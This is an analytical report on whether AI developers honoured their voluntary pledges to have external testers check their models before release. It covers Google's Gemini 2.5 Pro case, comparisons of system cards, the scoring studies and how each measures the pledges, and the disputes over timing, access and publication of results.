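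Several published accounts contain small errors in dates, which matter in a dispute about lateness but don't change the overall picture. PauseAI gives 9 April, the day the article appeared, as the date of Google's first statement to Fortune, but Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google first sent it on 2 April. Fortune and TIME later dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early.

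Google's first explanation was that the release was experimental. Its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company used such releases to collect feedback and would publish a model card when the model went into production. However, TIME noted that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The model cards weaken this explanation further. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, nominally describes a "preview" version, but its benchmark results come from the experimental model of 25 March. In a footnote to the card's 9 May version, Google confirmed that the model it had called the preview was the experimental one. The change of label in April therefore didn't mark a new model that had needed more testing.

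The first card also lists "assurance evaluations" by evaluators "who sit outside of the model development team". It places them among Google's own procedures and mentions nobody from outside the company, but a scorer reading quickly might count them as external testing.

On 17 April, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google had called any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". They also quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety testing before the release, but thought it might have finished and now be holding back results until a model reached all users.

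The longer card somewhat supports the second explanation, since it contains detailed test results for the March model. One important result was that the model had reached Google's early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the level that Google considers dangerous. But the card doesn't give the dates of the tests, so Bankston's first explanation remains possible.

The longer card has very little on outside testers. Google wrote that it tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks both internally and through "third party external testers", but it reported only the internal results. This left a gap on chemical weapons, because Google had no open-ended tests of its own for chemical risks, though it noted that its outside testers covered chemistry.

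By late June, Google had published short summaries of the external testers' findings. It also disclosed that the testers had focused on the 6 May version, six weeks newer than the first public release, and hadn't tested the final version. They used the same developer website as ordinary customers and could turn the safety filters down or off only as far as the site allowed. No external tester had tested the cheaper Flash models, which the scope clauses of both pledges arguably exempt.

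Google's disclosures don't show whether any outsider tested the March version before its release. Ee and O'Brien raised the question in 2023 of which version outsiders receive, and the disclosures show that in this case it was neither the first public version nor the last.

### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The press counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the page now lists 63. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, especially paragraph VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. The letter said a minimal model card had appeared "a month later", but the delay was 22 days.

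The signatories demanded that Google DeepMind treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each release which government bodies and other outsiders tested it and exactly when.

The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, quoted its statement that models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". TIME reported that Google had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March, but a reader could easily take the statement to mean that the institute had tested it before release, particularly as the statement described the checks as part of the development process. Google also named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

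The case against Google depends heavily on which sentence of the Seoul text one applies. Google did use outside testers, as signatories promised in the preamble, and the preamble sets no deadline. Paragraph I requires companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, but they need to consider external results only "as appropriate". PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of that paragraph.

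PauseAI's charge under paragraph VIII is stronger. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, and Google didn't answer. The paragraph has no deadline either, so Google could argue that it complied in August. But the letter's signatories have the better argument, because Google explained little voluntarily and answered the question only when 60 parliamentarians complained.

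Google had also made the White House commitments, which call for external red-teaming of every major new model in scope. Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope, because Google had presented it as ahead of its competitors. Whether Google met that commitment depends on when the external red-teaming had to take place, which the commitments don't specify.

The British government didn't take a position. On 2 July, about eight weeks before the letter, a parliamentarian asked what assessment it had made of Google's compliance in this case. In *Google: Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) answered on 7 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed Google's recent framework. Clark mentioned the institute's discussions with developers but gave no assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

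### What recent system cards disclose about testers

Developers now disclose more than Google did in April 2025. The table compares five recent models on the points that matter most for a release check. Its data come from the system cards and survey answers that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its 2026 index.

| Model | Outside organisations named | Risks they tested | Version they had | Publication of pre-release findings |
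|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | Biology, cyber and jailbreaks, among others | Helpful-only, for at least one tester | Testers need OpenAI's approval |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | Cyber, misalignment | Pre-release versions | Testers can publish after Anthropic's review |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | Each tester's own field | Safety filters off; Google made minor changes afterwards | Google DeepMind writes the summary |
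| Muse Spark | 8 | Biosecurity and harmful requests, among others | Helpful-only, for at least one tester | Not stated |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | – | – | – |

None of these developers reported letting outsiders publish pre-release findings without first going through the company. The public therefore usually sees the developer's summary of a test before the tester's own account, which it may never see. A checker can compare the two only if the tester has published separately.

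Google DeepMind has partly met the letter's third demand. It named its testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same three firms it had named to TIME, but didn't give exact dates. The list doesn't include UK AISI, although the parliamentary question of January 2026 was based on the premise that the institute had received Gemini 3, an earlier model in the series, before deployment. The institute may not have tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, or the company may have left it out. Outsiders can't find out which, because the government has a policy of not naming models.

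A named tester may have done something other than a test. OpenAI groups its work with outsiders into three kinds: independent evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks or scheming, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and specialists' views on a model's abilities after trying it on real tasks from their field. The third kind would arguably satisfy the White House wording about "domain experts", but it is much weaker evidence than a structured evaluation.

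Test conditions also matter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. A test of Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's public website and a test of the helpful-only version of GPT-5.5 would look the same in a list of names.

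For autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because the tester, UK AISI, itself published the finding about simulated supply-chain attacks. An unfavourable result from a government body is far better evidence of real outside testing than a developer's statement that testing took place. To show that the testing happened before deployment, a checker would also have to know when the institute received the model and whether it finished testing before the launch.

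### Famous cases and larger samples

Gemini 2.5 Pro attracted a parliamentary letter partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because it was nearby. Other companies' safety reports at the time were at least as late. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay for which critics attacked Google. When the letter came out, xAI had not published any safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

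A well-documented case can prove that one company was slow or evasive about one model, but it can't show how common this is or which company is worst. Companies that reporters watch closely will have more recorded failures. Estimating frequencies requires looking at many releases chosen by a fixed rule.

One such study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 others, or roughly two per card. The researchers call the visible layer of third-party evaluation "thin" and report that the same organisations recur across developers and that developers fund some of the evaluators they use. The researchers could map only what evaluators and funders disclose, so unnamed testers like those Google used in 2025 would be hard to trace.

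The AI Agent Index covers products instead of models. Its researchers used public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025 to study 30 prominent agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or managing business processes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 23 of the 30 came with no data from third-party testing, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25.

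This doesn't mean that 23 companies broke a pledge, because the index doesn't score pledges and includes products from companies that never made one. Most of the agents also run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so outsiders may well have tested the underlying model even if nobody outside the company tested the agent.

However, testing the model is only a partial substitute for testing the agent. Leon Staufer, who led the update, pointed out that important behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from its model. The White House commitments cover red-teaming of "models or systems" and list the effects of connecting a model to tools among the risks, so the count has some relevance to signatories that sell agents.

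### Whether developers respond to what testers find

External testing does little good if the developer ignores the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues (Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), examined whether companies had visibly acted on the results. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

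They then narrowed these down to 211 findings that they classified as adverse, meaning that each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific, proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found such a response to 25 of the 179 findings and none to the other 154 (86%). They also documented some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

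The 14% is best read as a minimum, because a developer that quietly repaired a flaw, or announced the repair without crediting the outsiders, would count as not having responded. The 86% can therefore include problems that companies fixed. Amazon says it changed its Nova models in response to feedback from outside red-teamers, but that statement probably wouldn't count either, since it doesn't connect a particular change to a particular finding. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is "limited public evidence" of consistent responses.

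The choice of reports may also push the figure up. When a tester finds a problem before release and the developer fixes it, the tester may never publish the finding, especially if publication needs the developer's approval. The study would then miss some of the cases where external testing worked best. Developers may also be more likely to withhold approval for findings they don't intend to act on, which would push the figure down.

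Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments require a company to announce what it did about a tester's finding, so a company could keep its promise to use external testers and still be among the 86%. But a developer could easily meet the study's standard by publishing a sentence that names the finding and the fix. The study's data end in August, before UK AISI's September result on GPT-6 Astra, but anyone can apply the same test to that result by checking whether OpenAI attributes a specific change to the institute's work.

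## Why scores differ so widely between companies

Studies that score the same AI companies mostly put them in a similar order, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google near the top. The studies agree much less about external testing. A company can score badly on it because no outsider tested its models, because outsiders did but the company never said so publicly, or because the company did say so and the scorers missed or rejected the evidence. Eight of the sixteen White House signatories got credit for external red-teaming. Even if all eight told the truth, the share of signatories that used outside testers could be anywhere from half to all.

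### Where the rankings agree and where they part

Four assessments overlap enough to compare. Wang and colleagues scored public documents against the White House commitments, Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks, AI Lab Watch combined companies' policies with their practices, and the Future of Life Institute averaged grades from experts. The table shows overall scores for the ten companies that appear in at least two of the four.

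| Company | White House pledge, end of 2024 | Safety frameworks, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 17% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 27% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 21% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 3% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 5% | 1.32 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | – |
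| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 3% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 1% | 0.47 |

Scores can't be compared across columns, and only the order of the companies means much. OpenAI's 83% and 33% are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave a full point for any disclosure that met a fairly modest criterion, while Stelling and colleagues measured companies against an "aspirational benchmark" taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

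The eight companies in both the White House and framework columns rank in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.86. Meta moves the most, from joint fifth among the eight to third. Microsoft's position depends much more on the assessor, as it is close to the leaders on the White House pledge but far behind them on AI Lab Watch. This is partly because six of its 22 White House points are for watermarking and bug bounties, while AI Lab Watch weights tests for dangerous capabilities heavily.

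This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because all four assessors read many of the same company documents, and the AI Safety Index also draws on SaferAI's evidence and AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. A company that publishes a lot will probably do well in all four columns, whatever it does in private.

The scores also cover different periods. Wang and colleagues judged Meta on Llama 3.3, while the Future of Life Institute judged it on Muse Spark, which came out more than a year later under new leadership. A difference between the two scores could reflect a change at Meta as easily as a difference in method.

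Most of the agreement disappears when only external testing is compared. Anthropic and OpenAI still lead on both the White House indicator and SaferAI's three criteria about outside testing. But Amazon, which made the next strongest written promises of the eight companies, has no White House point for external red-teaming. Nvidia has the point despite making no such promises. Google and Meta also have it, though they promised almost nothing in their frameworks. In 2026, Google named three outside testers and Meta named eight. The overall rankings are therefore a poor guide to who uses outside testers, even where they agree.

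### Practice, disclosure and detection

A company gets credit for external testing only if outsiders test its models, the company publishes this, and the scorers find the publication and accept it. A failure at any of these steps results in the same score of zero. Wang and colleagues' notes on the eight companies that didn't get the external testing point show roughly which step failed for each.

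| Company | What the researchers recorded | Apparent reason for the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Outside security researchers, partly through a bounty | Rejected as not an organised exercise |
| Amazon | Nothing under this indicator, but external red-teaming under another | Missed |
| Apple | Red-teaming projects with internal and external participants | Rejected as not a detailed regime |
| IBM | An outside firm red-teamed its models | Rejected for lack of detail |
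| Inflection | Outside experts commissioned to red-team | Rejected for lack of detail |
| Microsoft | Building capacity for external red-teaming | Unclear whether outsiders tested its models |
| Palantir | Nothing | No testing, or none disclosed |
| Salesforce | Two external red-teaming exercises | Rejected for lack of detail |

Palantir is the only one of the eight companies that appears to have published nothing relevant. Five of the others had published something, but the researchers judged it insufficient. Those judgements were mostly reasonable, but saying too little about testers is different from having none.

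Apple and Inflection had made much the same claim as IBM and Salesforce, so a scorer who accepted any statement that outsiders had red-teamed a company's models would give credit to thirteen of the sixteen companies instead of eleven. Microsoft would be the fourteenth, because it had told MIT Technology Review that it used outside red-teamers.

None of the eight zeros is good evidence that a company didn't use outside testers. To show that, an assessor needs something closer to an admission, which companies rarely make. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no external testing before release, and xAI had given the same answer a year earlier. Both companies were reporting on themselves, as with nearly everything else in these studies, but a company has little to gain from falsely denying that outsiders tested its model.

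### How missing disclosures distort a rate

An invented example shows how far a measured rate can fall below the true one. Suppose that ten companies have made a pledge, eight of them use outside testers, and four of those eight publish the fact. A scorer who finds and accepts all four disclosures will report a rate of 40%, although the true rate is 80%. If no company makes a false claim, the general relationship is:

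measured rate = share that test × share of those that disclose it × share of disclosures that scorers find and accept

In the example, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, or 40%. If the scorer rejected one of the four disclosures for lack of detail, the last factor would be 0.75 and the measured rate 30%. The scorer would also get 40% if only four companies used outside testers and all four said so. A measured rate of 40% is therefore consistent with either 80% or 40% of companies using outside testers, depending on how many of them disclose it.

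Two groups of companies can score differently even when they use outside testers at the same rate, because one group publishes more about it. Suppose five of the ten companies are large and five are small, and four in each group use outside testers. Three of the large companies publish this, but only one of the small ones does. The scorer will report rates of 60% and 20%, and may conclude that large companies are three times as likely to use outside testers, when the true rate is 80% in both groups.

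### What eight out of sixteen can establish

Nobody knows what share of the real signatories' external testing goes undisclosed, so we can't convert the measured 50% into a true rate. We can still work out the limits on that rate.

If all eight companies with accepted evidence had outsiders test their models, then at least 8 of the 16 companies (50%) used outside testers. The other eight may also have used them without adequately disclosing it, so the true share could be as high as 100%.

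Suppose that *f* of the eight credited companies had not used outside testers. The true share is then between (8 − *f*)/16 and (16 − *f*)/16. With two such companies, for instance, the range is 37.5% to 87.5%. But public documents alone don't reveal *f*. If it could be anything from zero to eight, the study alone can't rule out a true share of zero.

It is more realistic to doubt how much a company's statement proves than to treat every statement as a possible lie. Four of the eight points rest only on the public hacking event of 2023. If that event doesn't count, we don't know whether those four companies used outside testers, and the range becomes 25% to 100%. The scorer can narrow the range only by trusting more of what companies say. Believing all thirteen companies that had claimed some external red-teaming or taken part in the event gives a range of 81% to 100%.

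Asking companies directly helps because a "no" lowers the maximum share that could have had their models tested externally. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, four of nine companies named outside testers, one said it had commissioned none, and there was no information about the other four. If the five companies that gave information told the truth, between four (44%) and eight (89%) of the nine had their flagship model tested externally before release.

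The ranges for the White House signatories are for the share of companies that used outside testers at least once in about two years. The pledge requires outside testing for every major release, which is much harder to meet, so the share that did that can't be higher and may be far lower.

### Membership and signing date

Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, had an average overall score of 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. They also found that companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

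A small part of the first gap comes from how membership was scored. The researchers gave members two of the thirty points for belonging to the Forum, because companies share information through it. Without those two indicators, members average 72.6% and non-members 42.1%, so the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30. The gap is still large, and every member outscored every non-member. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the six members would take the top six places about once in 8,000 times.

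The external red-teaming indicator shows much less of a pattern. Four of the six members (67%) have the point, as do four of the ten other companies (40%). That gap of 27 percentage points isn't much smaller than the overall gap, but it comes from a single yes-or-no answer per company. If the eight points had been assigned to the sixteen companies at random, members would have received at least four of them about 30% of the time. The difference by signing date is even smaller. Four of the seven companies in the first group (57%) have the point, as do four of the eight in the second (50%).

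With groups this small, one score can change the picture. Correcting Amazon's zero would raise the members' rate from 67% to 83% and widen the gap to 43 points. The choice of evidence has a still greater effect:

| Evidence accepted | Forum members | Other companies | Signed July 2023 | Signed September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored, but without the hacking event | 4 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
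| As scored | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| As scored, plus other published claims of external red-teaming | 5 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 8 |

Only Forum members used outside testers under the strictest definition, but members and non-members hardly differ under the loosest. Plausibly, nearly all these companies had some contact with outside red-teamers, but the members were much better at documenting a programme of their own. The data aren't enough to confirm this, and choosing a definition after seeing its results makes any pattern less convincing.

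The two explanations are also nearly impossible to separate, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The exception, Inflection, never joined and scored 37%, below the average of the September group. One company is very weak evidence, but its score gives no reason to think that signing early helped.

Wang and colleagues considered whether the first group scored higher because it had more time to publish documents. They thought it more likely that its business practices fitted the commitments better, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. This seems right, because the groups signed less than eight weeks apart, too little time to explain a gap of 24 points. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Apple, which had only five months.

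### Other reasons for a low score

Some signatories had less to test. The White House asked essentially the same things of companies that build frontier models and companies that mainly sell software using them, and Wang and colleagues doubt that this makes sense. They allowed for the difference when scoring Palantir on model weights, but not on red-teaming. That is defensible, since a company can have outsiders attack a product that runs on another company's model. Still, Palantir's zero on red-teaming has quite different implications for public safety than a zero for a frontier developer would.

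Large companies can also afford more people to write documents, which is one reason that Stelling and colleagues scored only frameworks. But size can't be the whole explanation, as Apple came last in the White House study. Willingness to write things down may matter more. The eight signatories that had given accounts, published or otherwise, of how they were meeting the commitments averaged 67% overall, while the other eight averaged 40%. On external red-teaming, the two groups tied with four points each. Documentation may therefore explain much of the difference in overall scores, but it doesn't explain which companies scored on external red-teaming, largely because four companies got credit for the hacking event without any documentation of their own.

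Legal caution explains vague promises better than it explains silence about past tests. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A lawyer might well advise a company to write that it "may" involve outsiders. Stating that a particular firm tested a particular model in March carries less risk, because the company isn't promising to do it again. Publishing the firm's findings is riskier, because they could show that the company knew about a danger before release.

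Companies may also owe confidentiality to governments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some can't decide on their own to disclose what they have shared with officials. This is a good reason to withhold results, particularly on weapons, but a weaker reason to withhold the tester's name, since OpenAI and Anthropic both named UK AISI. A government might have asked another company to disclose nothing, but no company in these studies has given that as its reason.

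Chinese developers work under different rules, which may make them look less careful than they are. China's binding regulations require steps such as registering algorithms and assessing security before deployment, and its formally voluntary technical standards often serve as the benchmark for compliance. A developer that answers to a regulator has less need to publish a system card to persuade the public. The Future of Life Institute gives reviewers a summary of China's rules and suggests that they may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments.

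But according to the same summary, no national regulation or standard in force explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but the evaluations it requires cover only cyberattacks. Compliance with Chinese law is therefore not evidence that anyone tested a model for the dangers that the Seoul commitments concern. In the 2026 index, the French company Mistral and the American company xAI named no testers either, so the problem is not unique to Chinese companies.

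### Whether scoring disclosure rewards publicity

These studies mostly measure what companies say about themselves, so a company can raise its score by writing more without testing more. Stelling and colleagues concede that a developer with strong internal practices but sparse documents may score below one with weaker practices that documents them more clearly. They also warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make impressive commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

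A company may also have grounds to dispute a zero for red-teaming. Wang and colleagues point out that, of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting requires publication. A signatory that had independent experts test every major model but told nobody would have kept its red-teaming promise, so a zero for red-teaming would in effect penalise it under the wrong commitment.

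Wang and colleagues reply that companies should give public evidence that they kept a public promise. One stated aim of the commitments was to earn the public's trust, which a company can't do by asking people to take its word. The researchers also argue that companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. As an example of good practice, they cite a page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done on each, though they add that having such a page doesn't show that a company met any particular standard.

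The reply justifies asking for public evidence. A company that makes a public promise should expect to show that it kept it, and naming a tester is a small burden. But the reply doesn't justify treating a score of zero as a finding that no external testing took place. Missing documents show only that the company hasn't demonstrated that outsiders tested its models, and a ranking can easily lead readers to conclude that no outsiders did.

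Some kinds of self-reported evidence are also more credible than others. Admissions deserve the most weight, such as OpenAI's statement that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after staff were already using it widely. Specific claims that somebody else could contradict deserve the next most. If a company names a tester, the model and the dates, the tester could publicly deny a false claim. A general statement that a company "works with external experts" carries almost no such risk, and may be true even if nobody outside has tested the latest model. Google's disputed statement about UK AISI and Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to this vaguer kind. Companies probably leave things out or stay vague more often than they invent tests.

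Scorers could fix much of this by recording "testing shown", "testing denied" and "unknown" separately, and by noting who could confirm each claim. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets already contain most of that information. They list "No public mention" for DeepSeek and state that Z.ai commissioned no testing. But the letter grades don't show this information, and both companies got an F for risk assessment even though only Z.ai answered the question.

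## Disputes over what counts as keeping the pledge

Suppose a developer pays a firm to test a new model for two weeks before launch, through the same interface that customers will use. The developer describes the results in two sentences of its system card, and a government institute tests the model after launch. The developer has probably kept its promise under the wording of the White House pledge, but probably not under the rubric that Wang and colleagues wrote, and clearly not by the standard of some critics. The disagreement is about who counts as an outsider, when and how thoroughly outsiders must test, what should happen to their findings, and which models need testing.

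### What critics and defenders said in 2024

A year after the first companies signed the pledge, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* collected several judgements of their record. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He also saw some outright failures. For example, Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a risk on the White House list. Meta answered that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication.

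Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said the companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. He complained that nobody outside the companies knew the results of their red-teaming, or exactly what they were testing for. Chris Painter of METR didn't want to rely on voluntary testing indefinitely, and said "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

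Several people told Transformer that the voluntary approach is faster and more flexible than legislation, and that it lets policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Companies have made similar arguments. OpenAI promised to "pilot and refine" its governance practices in *Moving AI governance forward*, published when it signed the pledge. The industry's most detailed case for flexibility is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate". The Forum points out that few organisations can do this work well and that no technical standards for it exist.

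These positions are more compatible than they look, because Stein-Perlman was comparing conduct with the text, Fergusson wanted proof, and Painter wanted stronger rules. A company could have followed the exact wording of the 2023 pledge and still deserve all three criticisms.

### Who counts as an outsider

Paid contractors are the most common doubtful case. They bring skills a developer may lack, and somebody has to pay for the work, but they also want the developer to hire them again. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" as one function of outside assessors, which means designing a specialised test for the developer or adding staff at busy times. It concedes that this work is less about evaluating claims about a model's safety. A contractor who helps build the developer's own test is external in that someone else employs them, but they aren't checking the developer's conclusions.

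Excluding every evaluator paid by an AI company would go too far, because there is little other funding. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's founding members would start. The industry would still be paying, but an evaluator would depend less on the company whose model it was testing.

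Who chooses the test may matter more than who pays for it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A paid firm that applies its own methods addresses this criticism better than an unpaid firm that reruns the developer's tests.

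Invited experts fit the White House wording best, since the pledge mentions "independent domain experts", but Stein-Perlman doesn't think inviting them is enough. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, he described external red-teaming as several specialists each spending about 10 hours trying to make the model do something dangerous, and external evaluation as a team applying partly automated tests that it has spent something like 10,000 hours developing. Using this distinction, he concluded in May 2024 that companies weren't really using external evaluators, although he also listed external red-teaming that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta said they had done. He has a good case that evaluations reveal more, but the companies had promised the White House red-teaming.

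Few critics would deny that government institutes are external. The institutes have no commercial stake in the result, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders are particularly useful in classified fields, where a developer may lack the necessary data. Critics object to relying on the institutes because they often keep their findings private, so the public can't tell what the testing involved.

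The best argument for counting bounty hunters as external testers is scale. Longpre's *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* argues that general-purpose AI has too many possible flaws for a company's own staff to find, and that independent researchers need legal protection and financial incentives to report them. Some bounties also resemble organised red-teaming. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every one of five biological questions. But developers decide which flaws qualify. Transformer reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their bounties in 2024. The White House text also treats bounties as a separate promise, and Wang and colleagues' rubric follows it by not counting them as external red-teaming.

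### When outsiders have to test

The first White House commitment sets no deadline for testing, but the White House's July 2023 document opens with principles that come close to setting one. Under those principles, companies must establish that a product is safe before releasing it to the public, partly through external testing, and must publish the results. People at the time understood the pledge to mean testing before release. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) summarised the first promise as "pre-deployment AI security testing". KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that the companies had for the first time all committed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

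A company can reply that a statement of principles isn't one of the eight commitments. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 can add that their version of the text doesn't contain the statement, so the case for a deadline is stronger against Google or OpenAI than against Cohere or Nvidia.

The industry argues that timing should be flexible because different tests work best at different stages. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A review of the developer's methods is most useful early, while the developer can still change them. Repeating the developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, which might not exist until shortly before launch. These are sensible reasons to involve outsiders more than once, but they don't justify letting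 them start only after the model's public release.

### How much access and time is enough

Stein-Perlman wants evaluators to have somewhat deeper access than users will get. If evaluators can't make a model do something dangerous even without its safety filters, users who face those filters will probably fail too. If evaluators have only the filtered version, their failure may mean only that they ran out of time to find a jailbreak. He suggests that the developer either switch off each safeguard during the test or explicitly argue that users won't be able to get round it. Evaluators need even deeper access to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief could retrain the model.

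Developers have reasons to give outside testers less access. Early access can lead to leaks of release dates and new features, or to embarrassing demonstrations of a model misbehaving. Anthropic said that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support" from its staff. Stein-Perlman accepted that leaks were a risk, but didn't see why it should be hard to provide a version without filters or safety training through an ordinary API.

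A commenter on his post recalled another objection, from an employee of one of the developers, that external evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' capabilities. The remark is anonymous and secondhand, but it is plausible, since the staff know the model and have had it for longer. If it is true, a short external test through the public interface is weak evidence that a model is safe, and slow evaluators need more time and help.

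The Frontier Model Forum would match the depth of testing to the risk. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, it thinks a targeted check of the developer's own results may be enough, while a model near a threshold may also need outsiders to apply their own methods. This is a reasonable way to use scarce evaluators, but the developer usually measures how far the model is from the threshold, so its own tests determine how thoroughly outsiders test the model.

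No single number of days would suit every test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes giving an outside auditor a nearly final model at least a week before launch. That may be enough to run existing automated tests, the proposal's main subject, but hardly enough to study how a model behaves over long tasks. Commercial schedules can make even a week difficult. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week, and an employee's complaint that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

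### Publishing results and delaying a release

Fergusson's complaint about hidden results has some support in the text. In the sixth commitment, companies pledged to publish reports that include the results of adversarial testing. The White House let them withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities when publishing them would be irresponsible, but made no such exception for adversarial testing. A company that red-teams a model and publishes none of the results has therefore probably broken the sixth commitment, even if it has kept the first.

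*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), goes further and recommends that evaluators "maximize transparency" by default, so that others can judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. The best argument against full publication is that a detailed account of how a model helped to make a weapon could help somebody else to make one. Participants in a discussion that UK AISI wrote up saw this tension and did not settle what evaluators should share. But the argument applies mainly to methods and detailed findings. A developer can almost always publish the tester's name, the dates, the subject of the test and whether the tester found a serious problem.

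Neither pledge lets testers delay a release, so a company that overrules its testers may be reckless, but it hasn't broken either pledge by doing so. Stein-Perlman raised the possibility that a company could commit to not deploying a model until a particular external evaluation showed it was safe. He thought this was unlikely to happen without regulation, and didn't think any evaluation that existed in 2024 would be a great one to impose. Painter's call for "teeth" is similar, but it is a proposal for future rules.

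The industry holds that outside assessments, as the Frontier Model Forum puts it, "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. Without agreed standards, giving outside testers a veto might stop a safe model because of a badly designed test. A more modest duty would avoid that problem by requiring the developer only to wait for the testers' report before deciding on a release, and to publish its reasons if it went ahead despite a serious warning.

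### Updates and models that stay inside the company

The pledge companies made to the White House to use outside experts covers "major public releases of new models". Companies can reasonably argue that this excludes routine updates, which they release often. If the few capable evaluators had to test every update, they would have less time for the models that matter most.

A developer could improve a model slightly ten times, call none of the changes major, and end up with a far more capable system that no outsider had tested. Comparing each update with the last externally tested version, rather than with the previous version, would prevent this without requiring a new test for every update.

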